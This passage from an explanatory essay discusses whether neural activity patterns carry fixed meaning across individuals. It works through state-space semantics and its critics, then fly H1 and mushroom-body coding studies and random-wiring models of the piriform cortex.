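The second experiment varied the number of hidden units and used only the real and sequential encodings, with the real encoding now covering all 61 wavelengths in the original data. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each encoding. Correlations between the hidden layers and the input patterns averaged only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the hidden layers were not simply copying their inputs. But the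 correlation between networks trained on the real encoding and those trained on the sequential one was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed mostly to shorter training.

The number of neurons therefore made little difference, as Churchland's account requires. The evidence about different senses is weaker, because the real and gaussian inputs already had a correlation of nearly 1 before any learning, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential encoding amounted to a different sense, and agreement was lowest for that encoding.

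The networks also had the same five colour names as training targets, which alone could produce high correlations. Suppose each network placed all samples of a colour at a single point, with equally many samples of each colour, and the distances between the five points were unrelated across networks. About a fifth of all pairs of samples would then be at distance zero in every network. If the other distances had a standard deviation of 30 per cent of their average, the correlation between two networks would be about 0.69; at 15 per cent, it would be about 0.90. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that two networks sorted the colours in the same way, which their training required, but weaker evidence that the distances between colours were similar, for example that red was closer to purple than to green in both.

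Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method to a much wider range of networks. Networks that categorised colours developed consistent arrangements that matched the relations in human colour judgements. Those that recognised faces could arrange the categories differently from one another, and the arrangements did not always reflect how similar the faces were. This poses a difficulty for Churchland, whose own example was about faces. A possible explanation is that colours have an order that any network must preserve, while four families of faces can be separated equally well in many ways.

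### Does the same shape mean the same content?

*All at Sea in Semantic Space* was Fodor and Lepore's answer to Churchland's 1998 paper. Half of it argues that similarity of meaning could not replace sameness of meaning even if we could measure it. A theory on which "Nixon is dead" means something similar to Nixon's being dead won't tell us when the sentence is true, because lying in a coma on one's deathbed is also similar to being dead. Similarity won't explain what people do either, since someone who wants a diamond may refuse an imitation that is very like one. Things are always similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which respect that is.

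Churchland could reply that a perfect match of shapes would count as sameness, even if no two brains ever achieve it. But explanations of actual behaviour would still have to use similarity, so this reply doesn't solve the problem. The problem may not be very serious for A and B, because we can ask whether their patterns are similar enough for both animals to lick at the same odours. It is much harder to see how degrees of similarity could explain the logic of sentences.

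In the rest of the paper, Fodor and Lepore argue that Churchland confuses two kinds of space. In a neural space, each axis is the activity of a neuron. In a semantic space, each axis is a property that something can have, such as being heavy. Laakso and Cottrell showed how two networks can be in similar states even if they have different numbers of units. Fodor and Lepore say this has nothing in particular to do with meaning, since a similar question arises about how jets and diesels can both be engines.

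They give the example of two people who agree about how hard, heavy and black rocks are. One of them has a further axis for how alive things are, and thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock have the same position on the three axes they share, but it would be strange to call the concepts the same.

This is a good objection to comparing only the axes that two people share, but it is less effective against Churchland's 1998 proposal, which compares whole shapes. If one person thinks that rocks are very much alive, the distance from rocks to turtles and to much else will change, so the two people's shapes will differ. The more general complaint is harder to answer. Animal C's patterns match A's perfectly, although sounds cause C's. Under the 1998 proposal, Churchland could say that the different causes give the patterns different content, but then Fodor and Lepore can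 ask again why the causes are not enough on their own.

### Matching shapes without labels

Evan Tiffany, another philosopher, noticed that the argument also relied on causes in a less obvious way. To compare the distances in two networks, Laakso and Cottrell had to match each pattern in one with a pattern in the other, and they matched patterns caused by the same colour sample. In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, the 2007 book that contains *Neurosemantics*, Churchland concedes this but argues that patterns can be matched without using their causes.

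Suppose we remove the family names from the prototypes in two face networks, leaving two solids of the same irregular shape with unlabelled corners. We can lay the longest edge of one along the longest edge of the other, in either direction, and turn one solid around that edge until the remaining corners meet. If they don't meet in either direction, we try again with a mirror image of one solid. Corners that meet have the same meaning. If the shapes differ slightly, we look for the best fit, and the paired corners are only similar in meaning.

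The method works for A and B. In each animal, the longest side of the triangle joins the patterns for odours 1 and 3, and the pattern for odour 2 is closer to that for odour 1 than to that for odour 3. Someone who knew nothing about the odours could use these distances to work out that (1, 0) in A goes with (0, 1) in B. A symmetrical shape would allow more than one equally good pairing, but Churchland thinks such shapes will be very rare in large networks.

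However, the method works equally well for A and C. Churchland's 2007 account is purely internal, so it implies that A's pattern for an odour and C's pattern for a sound have the same meaning. Churchland accepts that this sort of meaning is close to what philosophers call narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the head. He also denies that reference to things in the world should be as central as most theories make it.

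A defender could add that the example is unrealistically small. Three patterns have only three distances between them, so they could easily match by accident. A hundred patterns have 4,950, and a hundred smells and a hundred sounds would be very unlikely to have the same arrangement. Using more patterns would make cases like C rare, but it would not explain why A's patterns are about smells.

### Newman's objection

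In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that perception tells us about the structure of the physical world but not what its contents are like in themselves. Newman argued that we would then know almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains, because any collection with the right number of members has whatever structure we like if we are free to choose the relations.

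For example, we can assign a number to each pair among three teaspoons: 0.63 to the first and second, 0.89 to the second and third, and 1.41 to the first and third. If we call these numbers distances, the teaspoons have exactly the same structure as A's patterns, but nobody thinks that A's brain represents teaspoons. So matching structure cannot give the patterns their content unless something limits which relations count.

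The usual reply is to count only relations that the system exploits. The relation among internal states must affect what the system does next, and the relation among outside things must help explain why doing that succeeds. Shea gives the example of place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another, and the rat can use these links to plan a route. The links represent which places are next to which because the rat relies on them to get around.

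A also uses some of its geometry. Its readout for odour 1 fires for any pattern of length 1 within about 26 degrees of (1, 0). This helps A if odours with nearby patterns tend to come with water. The numbers we gave to the teaspoons have no effect on A's licking or on whether it gets water. The reply also separates A from C, because C's success depends on relations among sounds.

The reply is a problem for Churchland because it brings back facts about use and the environment, which the 2007 account was designed to do without. It may also make much of the geometry irrelevant. A's readout depends on which patterns are close to odour 1's, but not on the exact distance between two patterns that are both far from that pattern. Laakso and Cottrell's measure gives that distance as much weight as any other.

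Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, propose that a system can exploit several structural similarities at once, and argue that a mechanism can then compare information across channels and detect inconsistencies. This would help a theory based on matching structures explain error, which a causal theory must also explain. If an animal's sense of smell indicates that food is to the left and its memory of the place indicates that it is to the right, at least one of them is wrong, and the conflict can affect what the animal does without an outside observer pointing it out.

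Neuroscientists now routinely compare distances between patterns, as Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini recommended in *Representational Similarity Analysis* (2008). But similar distances don't always show that two systems work in the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that comparisons between primate vision and artificial networks may have given contradictory results because researchers mistakenly inferred similar mechanisms from similar patterns of distances.

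The choice of measure also matters, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the field as "hopelessly replete with competing methods". We can choose whichever measure suits the purpose when geometry is only a convenient summary of data, but if geometry is supposed to determine what an animal's states mean, some fact about the animal has to give us reason to prefer one measure. That fact is most plausibly which relations the animal's readouts use.

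### How one pattern can carry its relations to others

When A smells odour 1, its neurons produce only (1, 0), so the patterns for odours 2 and 3 are not there to be compared with it. A researcher can calculate the distances between the patterns from recordings made at different times, but this seems to fit Brette's complaint that only an observer notices the relations among responses. It is unclear how a pattern's meaning could depend on patterns that are not occurring.

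In 2021 the neuroscientist Rafael Malach, writing about conscious experience, suggested that the relations between one activity pattern and others are physically present in the synapses, the connections between neurons, within a local area of cortex. These connections exist whether or not the other patterns are active.

Suppose A's two neurons have a connection that changes, each time an odour arrives, by the product of their responses. Odours 1 and 3 each activate only one neuron, so they don't change the connection. Odour 2 activates both and adds 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. When A next smells odour 1, neuron 1 passes some of its activity to neuron 2 through this connection, so the effect of odour 1 on the network now depends on A's earlier experience of odour 2. By the same rule, B's connection would be −0.48, which is inhibitory.

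On this view, a firing pattern alone does not determine its meaning, since the same pattern could occur in a network with different synapses. Two animals could share a meaning only if their synapses gave their patterns similar relations, and most recordings cannot establish that. Malach also has to explain why connections to currently silent neurons should affect what an active pattern means. Part of the answer is that a pattern becomes conscious only when its neurons excite one another in a burst of activity, which Malach calls an ignition. The synapses among the active neurons therefore contribute to the burst. It is less clear that connections with no effect on the burst could contribute to its content.

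### Structuralism about experience

Besides asking what a pattern represents, we can ask what it is like for an animal to smell odour 1, if it is like anything. In 2022 the philosopher Holger Lyre set out a programme called neurophenomenal structuralism, which defines each experience by its relations to other experiences. An experience of orange, for example, is defined partly by being more like experiences of red and yellow than like experiences of blue. Lyre expects the brain to contain a corresponding structure, so neuroscientists can look for neural activity whose relations match those among experiences.

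Someone could accept that geometry contributes to content and still think an experience has a quality independent of its relations to other experiences. On that view, A and B could have exactly matching geometries and both represent odour 1, even though it smelled different to each. Structuralism about experience rules this out if the matching geometries capture all the relations that matter.

Newman's objection applies here too, since too many things have the same abstract structure. Lyre responds by appealing to relations in space and time among events in the brain, which we can't assign as we please. But animal C is a bigger problem for a theory of experience than for a theory of content. We can say that C's patterns are about sounds because sounds cause them. This doesn't so easily explain why they are experiences of hearing, because people hear things in dreams when there is no sound.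 A structuralist therefore has to find the difference between hearing and smelling in the wider structure of C's experience. The same difficulty arises within a single sense if exchanging two colours, such as red and green, would leave the structure of colour experience unchanged.

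## Recordings from the same cell types in different insects

Renumbering B's neurons changed how similar A and B looked because there was no way to tell which neuron in A corresponded to which in B. In insects, anatomy often shows which neurons correspond. Many insect neurons have a position, shape and set of connections so distinctive that researchers can name them and find them again in every member of the species. If such a neuron responds differently in two flies, the difference can't come from matching the wrong cells. Some insects also rely on very few neurons for a given task, so destroying one can noticeably change the animal's behavior. This makes it more likely that the recorded activity matters to the animal.

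On a common view, an insect's nervous system is hard-wired, so the same neuron should do the same thing in every individual. If that were true, insect neurons would be the best place to look for a fixed meaning, at least within one species.

### Nine flies and one movie

The fly's visual system has one H1 neuron on each side of the brain. Each neuron fires rapidly when a large part of the scene moves horizontally from back to front, and nearly stops firing when the scene moves the other way. H1 is part of a network that helps the fly correct unwanted turns.

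In *Universality and individuality in a neural code*, Schneidman, Brenner and colleagues (2000) recorded from the H1 neuron in nine blow flies. They used freshly caught females instead of an inbred laboratory stock so that the flies would vary roughly as much as wild ones do. They excluded recordings only for noise or instability, not for unusual firing rates. Each fly, held still in wax, watched the same 40-second movie 90 times. The movie showed about 30 vertical bars, randomly dark or bright, that moved sideways together every 2 milliseconds.

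The average firing rate varied from 22 to 63 spikes per second, but the responses otherwise looked rather similar. Almost all the flies had their bursts and silences at the same points in the movie. To measure the finer differences, Schneidman and colleagues divided the recordings into 2-millisecond bins and wrote 1 for a bin with a spike and 0 for a bin without one. A short run of bins is a "word", such as 010001. A fly's vocabulary is how often it produces each word over the whole movie, and its codebook is how often it produces each word at each moment.

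They measured information in bits. One bit is what we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one fly from eight equally likely candidates therefore takes three bits, and picking out one from nine takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2. If *P*ᵢ(*W*) is the probability of word *W* in fly *i*, and *P*(*W*) is the average of that probability over the nine flies, then a single word gives us on average

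(1/9) Σᵢ Σ_W *P*ᵢ(*W*) log₂ [*P*ᵢ(*W*)/*P*(*W*)]

bits about which fly produced it. This is zero if all the flies have the same vocabulary, and 3.2 if no two of them have any word in common.

An observer who saw only the spikes would gain about 5 bits per second of information about which fly produced them, compared with 32 bits per second if the observer also knew what was on the screen. So the flies used similar spike patterns but differed much more in when they produced each pattern. At 32 bits per second, an observer could reliably tell a typical pair of flies apart in about 30 milliseconds. Flies chasing one another steer by what they see on about the same time scale, so the differences are large enough and appear quickly enough that they could matter in flight.

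The spikes also carried information about the movie, at rates from about 50 bits per second in some flies to about 150 in others. The information rate rose almost in proportion to the firing rate, averaging 2.39 bits per spike with a standard deviation across flies of only 0.24. Efficiency, the share of the variety in the spike trains that reflected the movie rather than noise, was also nearly constant across flies, at about 59 per cent.

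Schneidman and colleagues averaged the nine flies' codebooks to test whether a single codebook could serve them all. They calculated that someone using this common codebook, without knowing which fly had produced a word, would get 64 bits per second of information about the movie. Someone using each fly's own codebook would get an average of 92.3 bits per second, so the common codebook loses about 30 per cent of the information.

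Animals A and B show how such a loss arises. With the right codebook, each of their patterns identifies one of three odours, which gives us 1.58 bits. If we don't know which animal a pattern came from, four of the five possible patterns still identify the odour, but (0, 1) could be odour 3 in A or odour 1 in B. That pattern occurs a third of the time and leaves one bit of uncertainty, so we learn 1.25 bits on average.

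We can also calculate this loss from how much information a pattern gives about the animal. If we know the odour, we can always identify the animal from a pattern, which gives us 1 bit. If we don't know the odour, we can identify the animal two times in three, which gives us 0.67 bits. The difference, 0.33 bits, equals the information we lost about the odour. The same rule holds for the flies, where the difference between 32 and 5 bits per second matches, allowing for rounding, the 28 bits per second that the common codebook loses.

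To find out what the words stood for, Schneidman and colleagues averaged the motion that preceded each of several words. They compared two flies, one of which conveyed almost three times as much information as the other. In both, spikes followed motion in one direction and long silences followed motion in the other. The speed and duration of the motion, and how long before the spike it occurred, differed between the flies. Some combinations of spikes and gaps followed quite different motions in the two flies.

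The flies differed most in how they used spike timing. If spikes carried information only individually, the average would have been 1.64 bits per spike instead of 2.39. The other 0.75 bits come from patterns of spikes and gaps, and decoding with the common codebook loses more than half of that information.

A spike from H1 has the same rough meaning in all these flies, but the exact meaning of a word like 010001 depends on the fly. Some of the agreement was inevitable, because the researchers recognised H1 partly by the direction of motion it responds to. But it was not inevitable that they would find such a neuron in every fly, in the same part of the brain and with the same kind of connections.

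The 30 per cent figure applies to someone who reads each short word in isolation. Someone who tracked the spikes for longer could work out which of the nine flies they came from and switch to that fly's codebook. Identifying one fly out of nine takes at most 3.2 bits, so the total loss over a long recording could never exceed that. The fly's own brain has a further advantage, because the neurons that receive H1's signals have only ever received them from that one H1 and could have adjusted to it as the fly developed. Recordings from H1 alone can't show whether they did. If they did, two flies might extract the same information about motion from rather different spike trains.

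### Blow flies and flesh flies

In *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code*, Kfir, Renan and colleagues (2012) used a similar experiment to investigate where the differences come from. They recorded from H1 in six blow flies and 18 flesh flies, which belong to a different family. Six of the flesh flies grew up in visual conditions similar to the blow flies'. Another six grew up outdoors in a transparent cage, and the last six grew up outdoors behind a white curtain that let in daylight but hid the surroundings.

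The blow flies fired faster than the flesh flies reared the same way (86 spikes per second compared with 59) and responded about 2 milliseconds later. They conveyed more information about the movie (122 bits per second compared with 101) but less with each spike (1.4 bits compared with 1.7). So the constancy that Schneidman and colleagues found among blow flies does not extend to flies in general. The blow flies' 1.4 bits per spike was also well below the earlier 2.39, so the figure presumably depends on the details of the experiment as well.

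Kfir and colleagues also calculated how quickly someone who knew the stimulus could tell two flies apart. For a blow fly and a flesh fly, which belong to different families, the rate was 20.7 bits per second. For two flesh flies from the different outdoor cages it was still 14.0, about two-thirds as high. Correcting for the delay in the blow flies' responses reduced the figures only slightly.

Only some of these differences are in meaning. The word 10101010 followed similar motions in both families, but one family used it more often, much as one English speaker may say "sofa" more often than another. Other words followed different motions in the two families, which is closer to the "gift" case.

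The flesh flies raised with a view of the outdoors differed from those raised behind the curtain no more than flies from the same cage differed from one another. Kfir and colleagues suggest that genes, rather than visual experience, regulate how H1's code varies. They may be right, but six flies per group is few for detecting a small effect, and the experiment tested only one kind of experience. The team also could not identify the species of the female flesh flies with certainty, so some of the variation within that family may be between species.

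### From the nose to the mushroom body

H1 is a single neuron in a system that flies seem to inherit more or less complete. With smell, we can follow one stimulus through several stages of the brain, including one that flies need for learning. In the fruit fly *Drosophila*, the main route has four stages:

1. About 1,200 receptor neurons on each side of the head detect odours. Those with the same type of receptor send their fibres to the same small ball of tissue, called a glomerulus. There are about 50 glomeruli.
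2. About 150 projection neurons on each side carry signals from the glomeruli to two other regions. One is the lateral horn, which researchers associate with inborn responses to odours, and the other is the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about odours.
3. The mushroom body contains 2,000 to 2,500 Kenyon cells, each of which receives signals from up to about ten projection neurons. According to *Induction of aversive learning through thermogenetic activation of Kenyon cell ensembles*, an odour activates only about 5 per cent of them.
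4. The Kenyon cells send signals to just 34 output neurons, which influence what the fly does.

Projection neurons from the same glomerulus respond similarly in different flies. Murthy and colleagues recorded from 16 of these neurons, from seven glomeruli, and used a program to group them by the similarity of their responses. The program had no information about anatomy, but it placed neurons from the same glomerulus together every time. So at this stage of the olfactory pathway, a researcher could use a codebook from one fly to read another fly's responses fairly well.

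That is not true of the Kenyon cells, which Murthy and colleagues compared across 27 flies. They recorded from a group of about 23 cells that a genetic marker labels in every fly. If the same 23 cells recur in every fly, the 27 recordings must include some of them more than once. The chance would then be over 99 per cent that at least 13 of the recordings had a counterpart in another fly, and the expected number would be 18.5. But only one pair of recordings had matching spikes.

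Many Kenyon cells rarely spike, so Murthy and colleagues also compared the smaller voltage changes that reflect a cell's inputs. Even the pair that had matched looked different by this measure. A single cell's responses to repeated presentations of an odour were far more alike than the responses of different cells, so unreliable responses can't explain the lack of matches.

The Kenyon cells might have been wired identically in every fly and responded differently only because their inputs, the projection neurons, vary a little. To test this, Murthy and colleagues simulated Kenyon cells with identical wiring and gave them inputs that varied between flies as much as the real ones did. In samples of 27 simulated cells, their method found an average of more than 14 with a counterpart, compared with fewer than three in the real recordings. To get so few in the simulation, they had to change at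 least two of each cell's five inputs from one fly to the next. They assumed that Kenyon cells simply add up their inputs, which seems reasonable given how the recorded cells behaved.

Anatomical work supports the same conclusion. In 2013, researchers used dye to trace the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells and found that no two received signals from the same combination of glomeruli. *Evolution of connectivity architecture in the Drosophila mushroom body* (2024) reports similarly randomised inputs in three *Drosophila* species, so the randomness is not limited to one laboratory strain.

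Kenyon cells may therefore be a real example of neurons with no correct numbering, for which the claim of fixed meaning has no definite sense. Flies could still share meanings. As Murthy and colleagues point out, the neurons that receive signals from the Kenyon cells need an odour's pattern to be stable within one fly, not the same in all flies. When a fly learns that an odour is dangerous, it can strengthen or weaken the connections from whichever cells respond to it. The review *Drosophila olfaction* (2022) mentions that random wiring may have the advantage of letting flies attach meaning to odours that evolution could not have prepared them for.

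### How random is the wiring?

More complete wiring diagrams have since revealed some order. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, found that projection neurons for food odours converge on particular types of Kenyon cell more than expected by chance. Cheng, Charng and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila*, found a broader pattern in a different fly's brain. They used a nearly complete map, made from electron microscope images, of the connections between 106 projection neurons and 1,745 Kenyon cells.

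Kenyon cells belong to three main classes, which differ in where their fibres go. Cheng and colleagues compared the real connections with shuffled versions in which every neuron kept the same number of connections. For 46 of the 52 glomeruli, the projection neurons connected to at least one class of Kenyon cell more or less often than in the shuffled versions. Projection neurons for food odours connected to all three classes. A group that included neurons for some pheromones, the chemical signals flies use to attract mates, connected mainly to one class, the γ cells.

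The 2013 study may have found no such order because its sample was too small and incomplete. When Cheng and colleagues drew equally small and incomplete samples from their own data, the order disappeared. They estimate that detecting it takes at least 80 to 100 cells of a single class, with most of their connections known.

Since a wiring diagram describes one fly, Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the pattern holds in others. They used the diagram to predict how strongly different classes would respond to eight odours, then imaged living flies with a protein that glows more brightly when neurons are active. The predictions accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in the measured differences between classes. In the brain that Zheng and colleagues had studied, one group of projection neurons also connected mainly to γ cells, but those for food odours connected less evenly to all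 three classes. Cheng and colleagues attribute this difference to gaps in that brain's data, where γ cells have only about half as many input sites.

The order in the wiring restores a little of the fixed meaning that Murthy's results seemed to rule out. If α/β cells, another of the three classes, are unusually active, an observer can guess that the fly is probably smelling something like food, and this guess should work in any fly. To identify the food, the observer would need to know which individual α/β cells respond to it in that fly. Cheng and colleagues accept that single cells may have no counterparts in other flies, and *Connectivity biases generate a learning hierarchy in the Drosophila mushroom body* (2025) likewise describes the wiring as random for single cells but biased overall.

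### Output neurons that become individual

Unlike Kenyon cells, the output neurons are few and distinctive enough for researchers to match them across flies. In *Plasticity-driven individualization of olfactory coding in mushroom body output neurons*, Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015) measured these neurons' responses to ten odours, using five flies for each neuron type or small group of types. Some types responded consistently from fly to fly, but others did not. The most variable was α2sc. Each side of the brain has exactly one α2sc neuron, so the researchers could not have confused it with another of the same type.

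Hige and colleagues compared the left and right α2sc neurons in eight flies and found that the two sides of each brain responded almost identically. Variability inherited from the randomly wired Kenyon cells therefore probably doesn't fully explain why α2sc differs between flies. If it did, a fly's left and right neurons would differ as much as those of two different flies, because the wiring should be as random between the two sides of one brain as it is between two brains.

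This resembles A and B, but within one head. Hige and colleagues inferred from other studies that the Kenyon cells on the left and right respond in different patterns. If they do, the readouts on the two sides produce the same result from different codes. Between flies, however, the same named readout cell can produce different results.

The total activity of the Kenyon cells where they meet α2sc was similar from fly to fly, so α2sc must do more than add up everything that reaches it. Its branches spread widely enough to receive signals from most of the Kenyon cells nearby. But when Hige and colleagues recorded from α2sc together with a single Kenyon cell, the Kenyon cell excited α2sc in only seven of 24 pairs. α2sc seems to respond to only some of the Kenyon cells, and to different ones in each fly.

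Learning is a plausible source of these differences. Hige and colleagues repeated the comparison in flies with a mutation in *rutabaga*, a gene that flies need for normal learning. In eight mutants, α2sc's responses varied much less from fly to fly, and were about as similar between two flies as between the two sides of one brain. Nine normal flies still showed the usual difference. This fits Mittal and colleagues' model of how output neurons can be alike without learning.

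It is less certain that experience made the normal flies differ from one another. Nobody had trained them, and they grew up in the same conditions, in some cases in the same vial. The mutants had the faulty gene throughout their lives, so it could have affected how their brains developed. Hige and colleagues showed that the differences depend on *rutabaga*, but did not identify which events in a fly's life produced them.

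If learning did produce them, though, strong activity in α2sc might mean one thing in one fly and something else in another, because on a theory like Shea's a state can get its content from what learning has stabilised. That would be a "gift" case in a neuron whose counterpart in other flies is undisputed. To establish it, researchers would have to find out what α2sc contributes to each fly's behaviour as well as which odours excite it.

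Despite variation in single neurons, the output neurons do seem to preserve the broad distinction between odours that flies approach and odours they avoid. Hige and colleagues combined recordings from 17 flies into artificial populations, each with one example of every type they had measured. A program that classified odours from these populations sometimes confused similar ones, but it never confused vinegar or yeast, which attract flies, with carbon dioxide or citronella, which repel them.

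### Differences that predict what a fly prefers

Projection neurons are much more consistent across flies than Kenyon cells are. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* links their remaining variation to odour preference, which suggests that some of it is not noise. Each fly spent three minutes in a tunnel with two unpleasant odours, 3-octanol and 4-methylcyclohexanol, flowing in from opposite ends. The researchers then held the fly under a microscope and measured the responses of five glomeruli to 12 odours and plain air. They imaged the receptor neurons in some flies and the projection neurons in others.

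Each fly yielded dozens of measurements, so some were bound to match the flies' preferences by chance. The researchers therefore reduced each fly's responses to a few summary scores, each a weighted sum of the measurements, and tested no more than five. The best score from the receptor neurons accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in preference among 35 flies. One score from the projection neurons accounted for 15 per cent among 47 flies, and for 31 per cent among another 22 tested several weeks later. That score was roughly the difference between the responses of two glomeruli, DM2 and DC2. Flies in which DM2 responded more strongly relative to DC2 tended to prefer 4-methylcyclohexanol.

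Smelling an odour can change how neurons respond afterwards, so the score might have reflected what a fly had just smelled instead of what it preferred. To check this, the researchers exposed other flies, which had no control over what they smelled, to the same sequences of odours that earlier flies had experienced while moving freely. In 27 of these flies, the score accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation in the odours they had received, which supports the view that the score reflects preference.

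The differences may arise at the connections between receptor neurons and projection neurons. The density of a protein at those connections also predicted preference, but it accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in 53 flies, and the result was not statistically significant in the test group alone. In a simulation of 3,062 neurons with wiring taken from a real fly, varying the receptor-to-projection connections produced differences between flies much like the measured ones, but varying the local neurons that link the glomeruli did not.

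All this evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not alter the activity of DM2 or DC2 to see whether a fly's preference changed. Most of the variation in preference also remains unexplained. Some of that is measurement error, since a fly's behaviour in a tunnel varies from one occasion to the next. The researchers estimate that with perfect measurements the neural responses would account for about 46 per cent of the variation, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 90 per cent.

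A fly with an unusually strong response in DM2 tended to have one for many odours, not just for octanol. This suggests that the flies had much the same code and differed in how strongly some glomeruli responded, rather than having one odour's pattern exchanged for another's, as in a "gift" case. Two such flies could both detect octanol and tell it from methylcyclohexanol, but differ in which they found more unpleasant. Whether their patterns then differ in meaning depends on whether an odour's unpleasantness is part of the content, which Millikan's theory allows more readily than Neander's.

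## Mathematical models of agreement between randomly wired brains

The piriform cortex is a mammalian counterpart to the fly's mushroom body, and its neurons also seem to take their inputs more or less at random. A mouse has about 1,000 types of odour receptor. Receptor neurons of one type send their fibres to the same few glomeruli in the olfactory bulb, in much the same places in every mouse. Fibres from each glomerulus then spread widely over the piriform cortex without this order. Each cortical neuron receives signals from a scattered set of glomeruli, so the same odour should activate different neurons in two mice.

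Roland, Deneux and colleagues (2017), in *Odor identity coding by distributed ensembles of neurons*, recorded from 1,706 piriform neurons at six sites in three anaesthetised mice, using 13 odours. About 20 per cent of the neurons responded with increased activity and 11 per cent with reduced activity. Neurons that preferred the same odour were no closer together than expected by chance. A linear decoder trained on all 1,706 neurons still identified the odour on 94 per cent of trials, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing.

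Scattered patterns can therefore identify an odour, but an animal also has to respond to odours it has never smelled. If two mice have learned that the smell of one flower comes before water, will they both lick when they smell a different flower? Some critics doubted that even one randomly wired brain could generalise like this. According to the Simons Foundation's *In Olfactory System, a Balance of Randomness and Order* (2020), they worried that random wiring might make the patterns for lemons and limes so different that nothing in the cortex would show that the two smells are similar.

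### Why the particular wiring drops out

The model that Schaffer and colleagues built to answer this has four steps:

1. An odour produces a list of activity levels in the glomeruli, and this list is the same in every simulated brain.
2. Each cortical neuron multiplies these levels by its own random weights and adds up the results.
3. The neuron fires only if the total passes a threshold.
4. A readout adds up the activity of the cortical neurons, using weights set by training.

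Each brain gets its own random weights in the second step, so no neuron in one brain has a counterpart in another. However, the patterns for two odours overlap to the same degree in each brain. A simplified version of the model, with Gaussian (bell-shaped) weights centred on zero and a threshold of zero, shows why. These settings make the arithmetic easy but differ from those in the published model.

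The glomerular activity for each of two odours forms an arrow in a space with one axis per glomerulus. The angle between the arrows is θ, and its cosine, *r*, measures how similar the two inputs are. A cortical neuron's weights also form an arrow, which is equally likely to point in any direction because the weights are Gaussian. With a threshold of zero, the neuron fires for an odour when its arrow is within 90 degrees of the odour's arrow, so half of all neurons fire for any given odour.

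To find how many fire for both odours, we need only the part of each neuron's arrow that lies in the plane of the two odour arrows. The directions in that plane within 90 degrees of both odours form a wedge of 180° − θ. If *r* is 0.5, θ is 60 degrees and the wedge is 120 degrees, a third of the full circle. In general, with the arcsine in radians, the share of neurons active for both odours is

(180° − θ)/360° = 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/(2π)

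This formula doesn't depend on the weights of any particular brain. A real brain has a limited number of neurons, so its overlap will differ a little from the predicted value. For *r* = 0.5, the typical error is about 0.047 with 100 neurons and 0.005 with 10,000. The mouse piriform cortex has around half a million neurons, according to the Kavli Foundation's *Widespread Connections Among Neurons Help the Brain Distinguish Smells*, and with that many the error would be below 0.001.

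| Similarity of the inputs (*r*) | Share of neurons active for both odours | Correlation between the cortical patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Random wiring makes similar odours easier to tell apart, since a similarity of 0.9 in the bulb becomes a correlation of 0.71 in the cortex. But it preserves the ranking of odour pairs by similarity, so lemon and lime still have more similar patterns than lemon and garbage. Schaffer and colleagues answered the critics by showing that their model's patterns were less correlated than its inputs, but still correlated enough to support generalisation. When they imaged the piriform cortex, they also found that correlations persist from bulb to cortex.

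The formula gives a very different result for patterns in different brains. If the neurons in each of two brains are numbered in any order, one odour activates the same-numbered neuron in both brains for 1/4 of the numbers. Two unrelated odours in one brain have the same overlap, so a readout copied from one brain into the other would be useless. The brains still have nearly the same representational geometry, as A and B did after the quarter turn. Here, averaging over many random neurons produces that similarity without anyone applying a rotation.

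Large random codes make one kind of evidence against fixed meaning harder to find. With thousands of neurons, almost no odour will naturally produce in the second brain the exact pattern that goes with a given odour in the first. "Gift" cases, in which the same activity goes with different odours in the two brains, should therefore be common among single neurons and small groups but very rare for whole patterns.

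The argument also holds under more realistic assumptions. With a higher threshold, fewer neurons fire and the formula changes, but the overlap still depends only on the threshold and the similarity of the inputs, as long as all odours drive the bulb equally strongly. The weights needn't be Gaussian either, because a sum of many independent random contributions is approximately Gaussian. Sparse activity makes small samples less reliable. If each odour activates 20 per cent of neurons, only 4 per cent will respond to both of two unrelated odours, and in a sample of 100 neurons the typical error in that overlap is about 2 percentage points.

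### Two readouts that learn the same lesson

Suppose two animals get water after odour 1 and nothing after odour 2. In each animal, training strengthens the connection to a readout from every neuron active for odour 1, and weakens the connection from every neuron active for odour 2 by the same amount. The readout's input for a new odour is then the share of neurons active for both that odour and odour 1, minus the share active for both that odour and odour 2.

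Each of these shares depends only on how similar the odours are in the bulb. If odours 1 and 2 are unrelated, and the new odour has a similarity of 0.5 to odour 1 and zero to odour 2, the readout in either animal receives an input of about 1/3 − 1/4, or 0.083. If the animals lick whenever this input is positive, both will lick, even though training changed different connections in each.

With only 100 neurons, however, the typical error in this difference is about 0.049, and two such animals would disagree about the new odour roughly 9 per cent of the time. If the new odour's similarity to odour 1 were only 0.1, they would disagree roughly 47 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. With 10,000 neurons, that 47 per cent would drop to about 0.1 per cent.

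Agreement about faint similarities thus takes many more neurons than agreement about obvious ones. Schaffer and colleagues use a similar point to explain why the piriform cortex is so large. Neuroscience News' *A Rose is a Rose is a Rose* reports that researchers could account for only about 50,000 of the roughly one million piriform neurons in a human brain, which was puzzling because neurons use a lot of energy. In the model, telling odours apart and sorting them into categories takes far fewer neurons than the cortex contains, but generalising consistently may take all of them.

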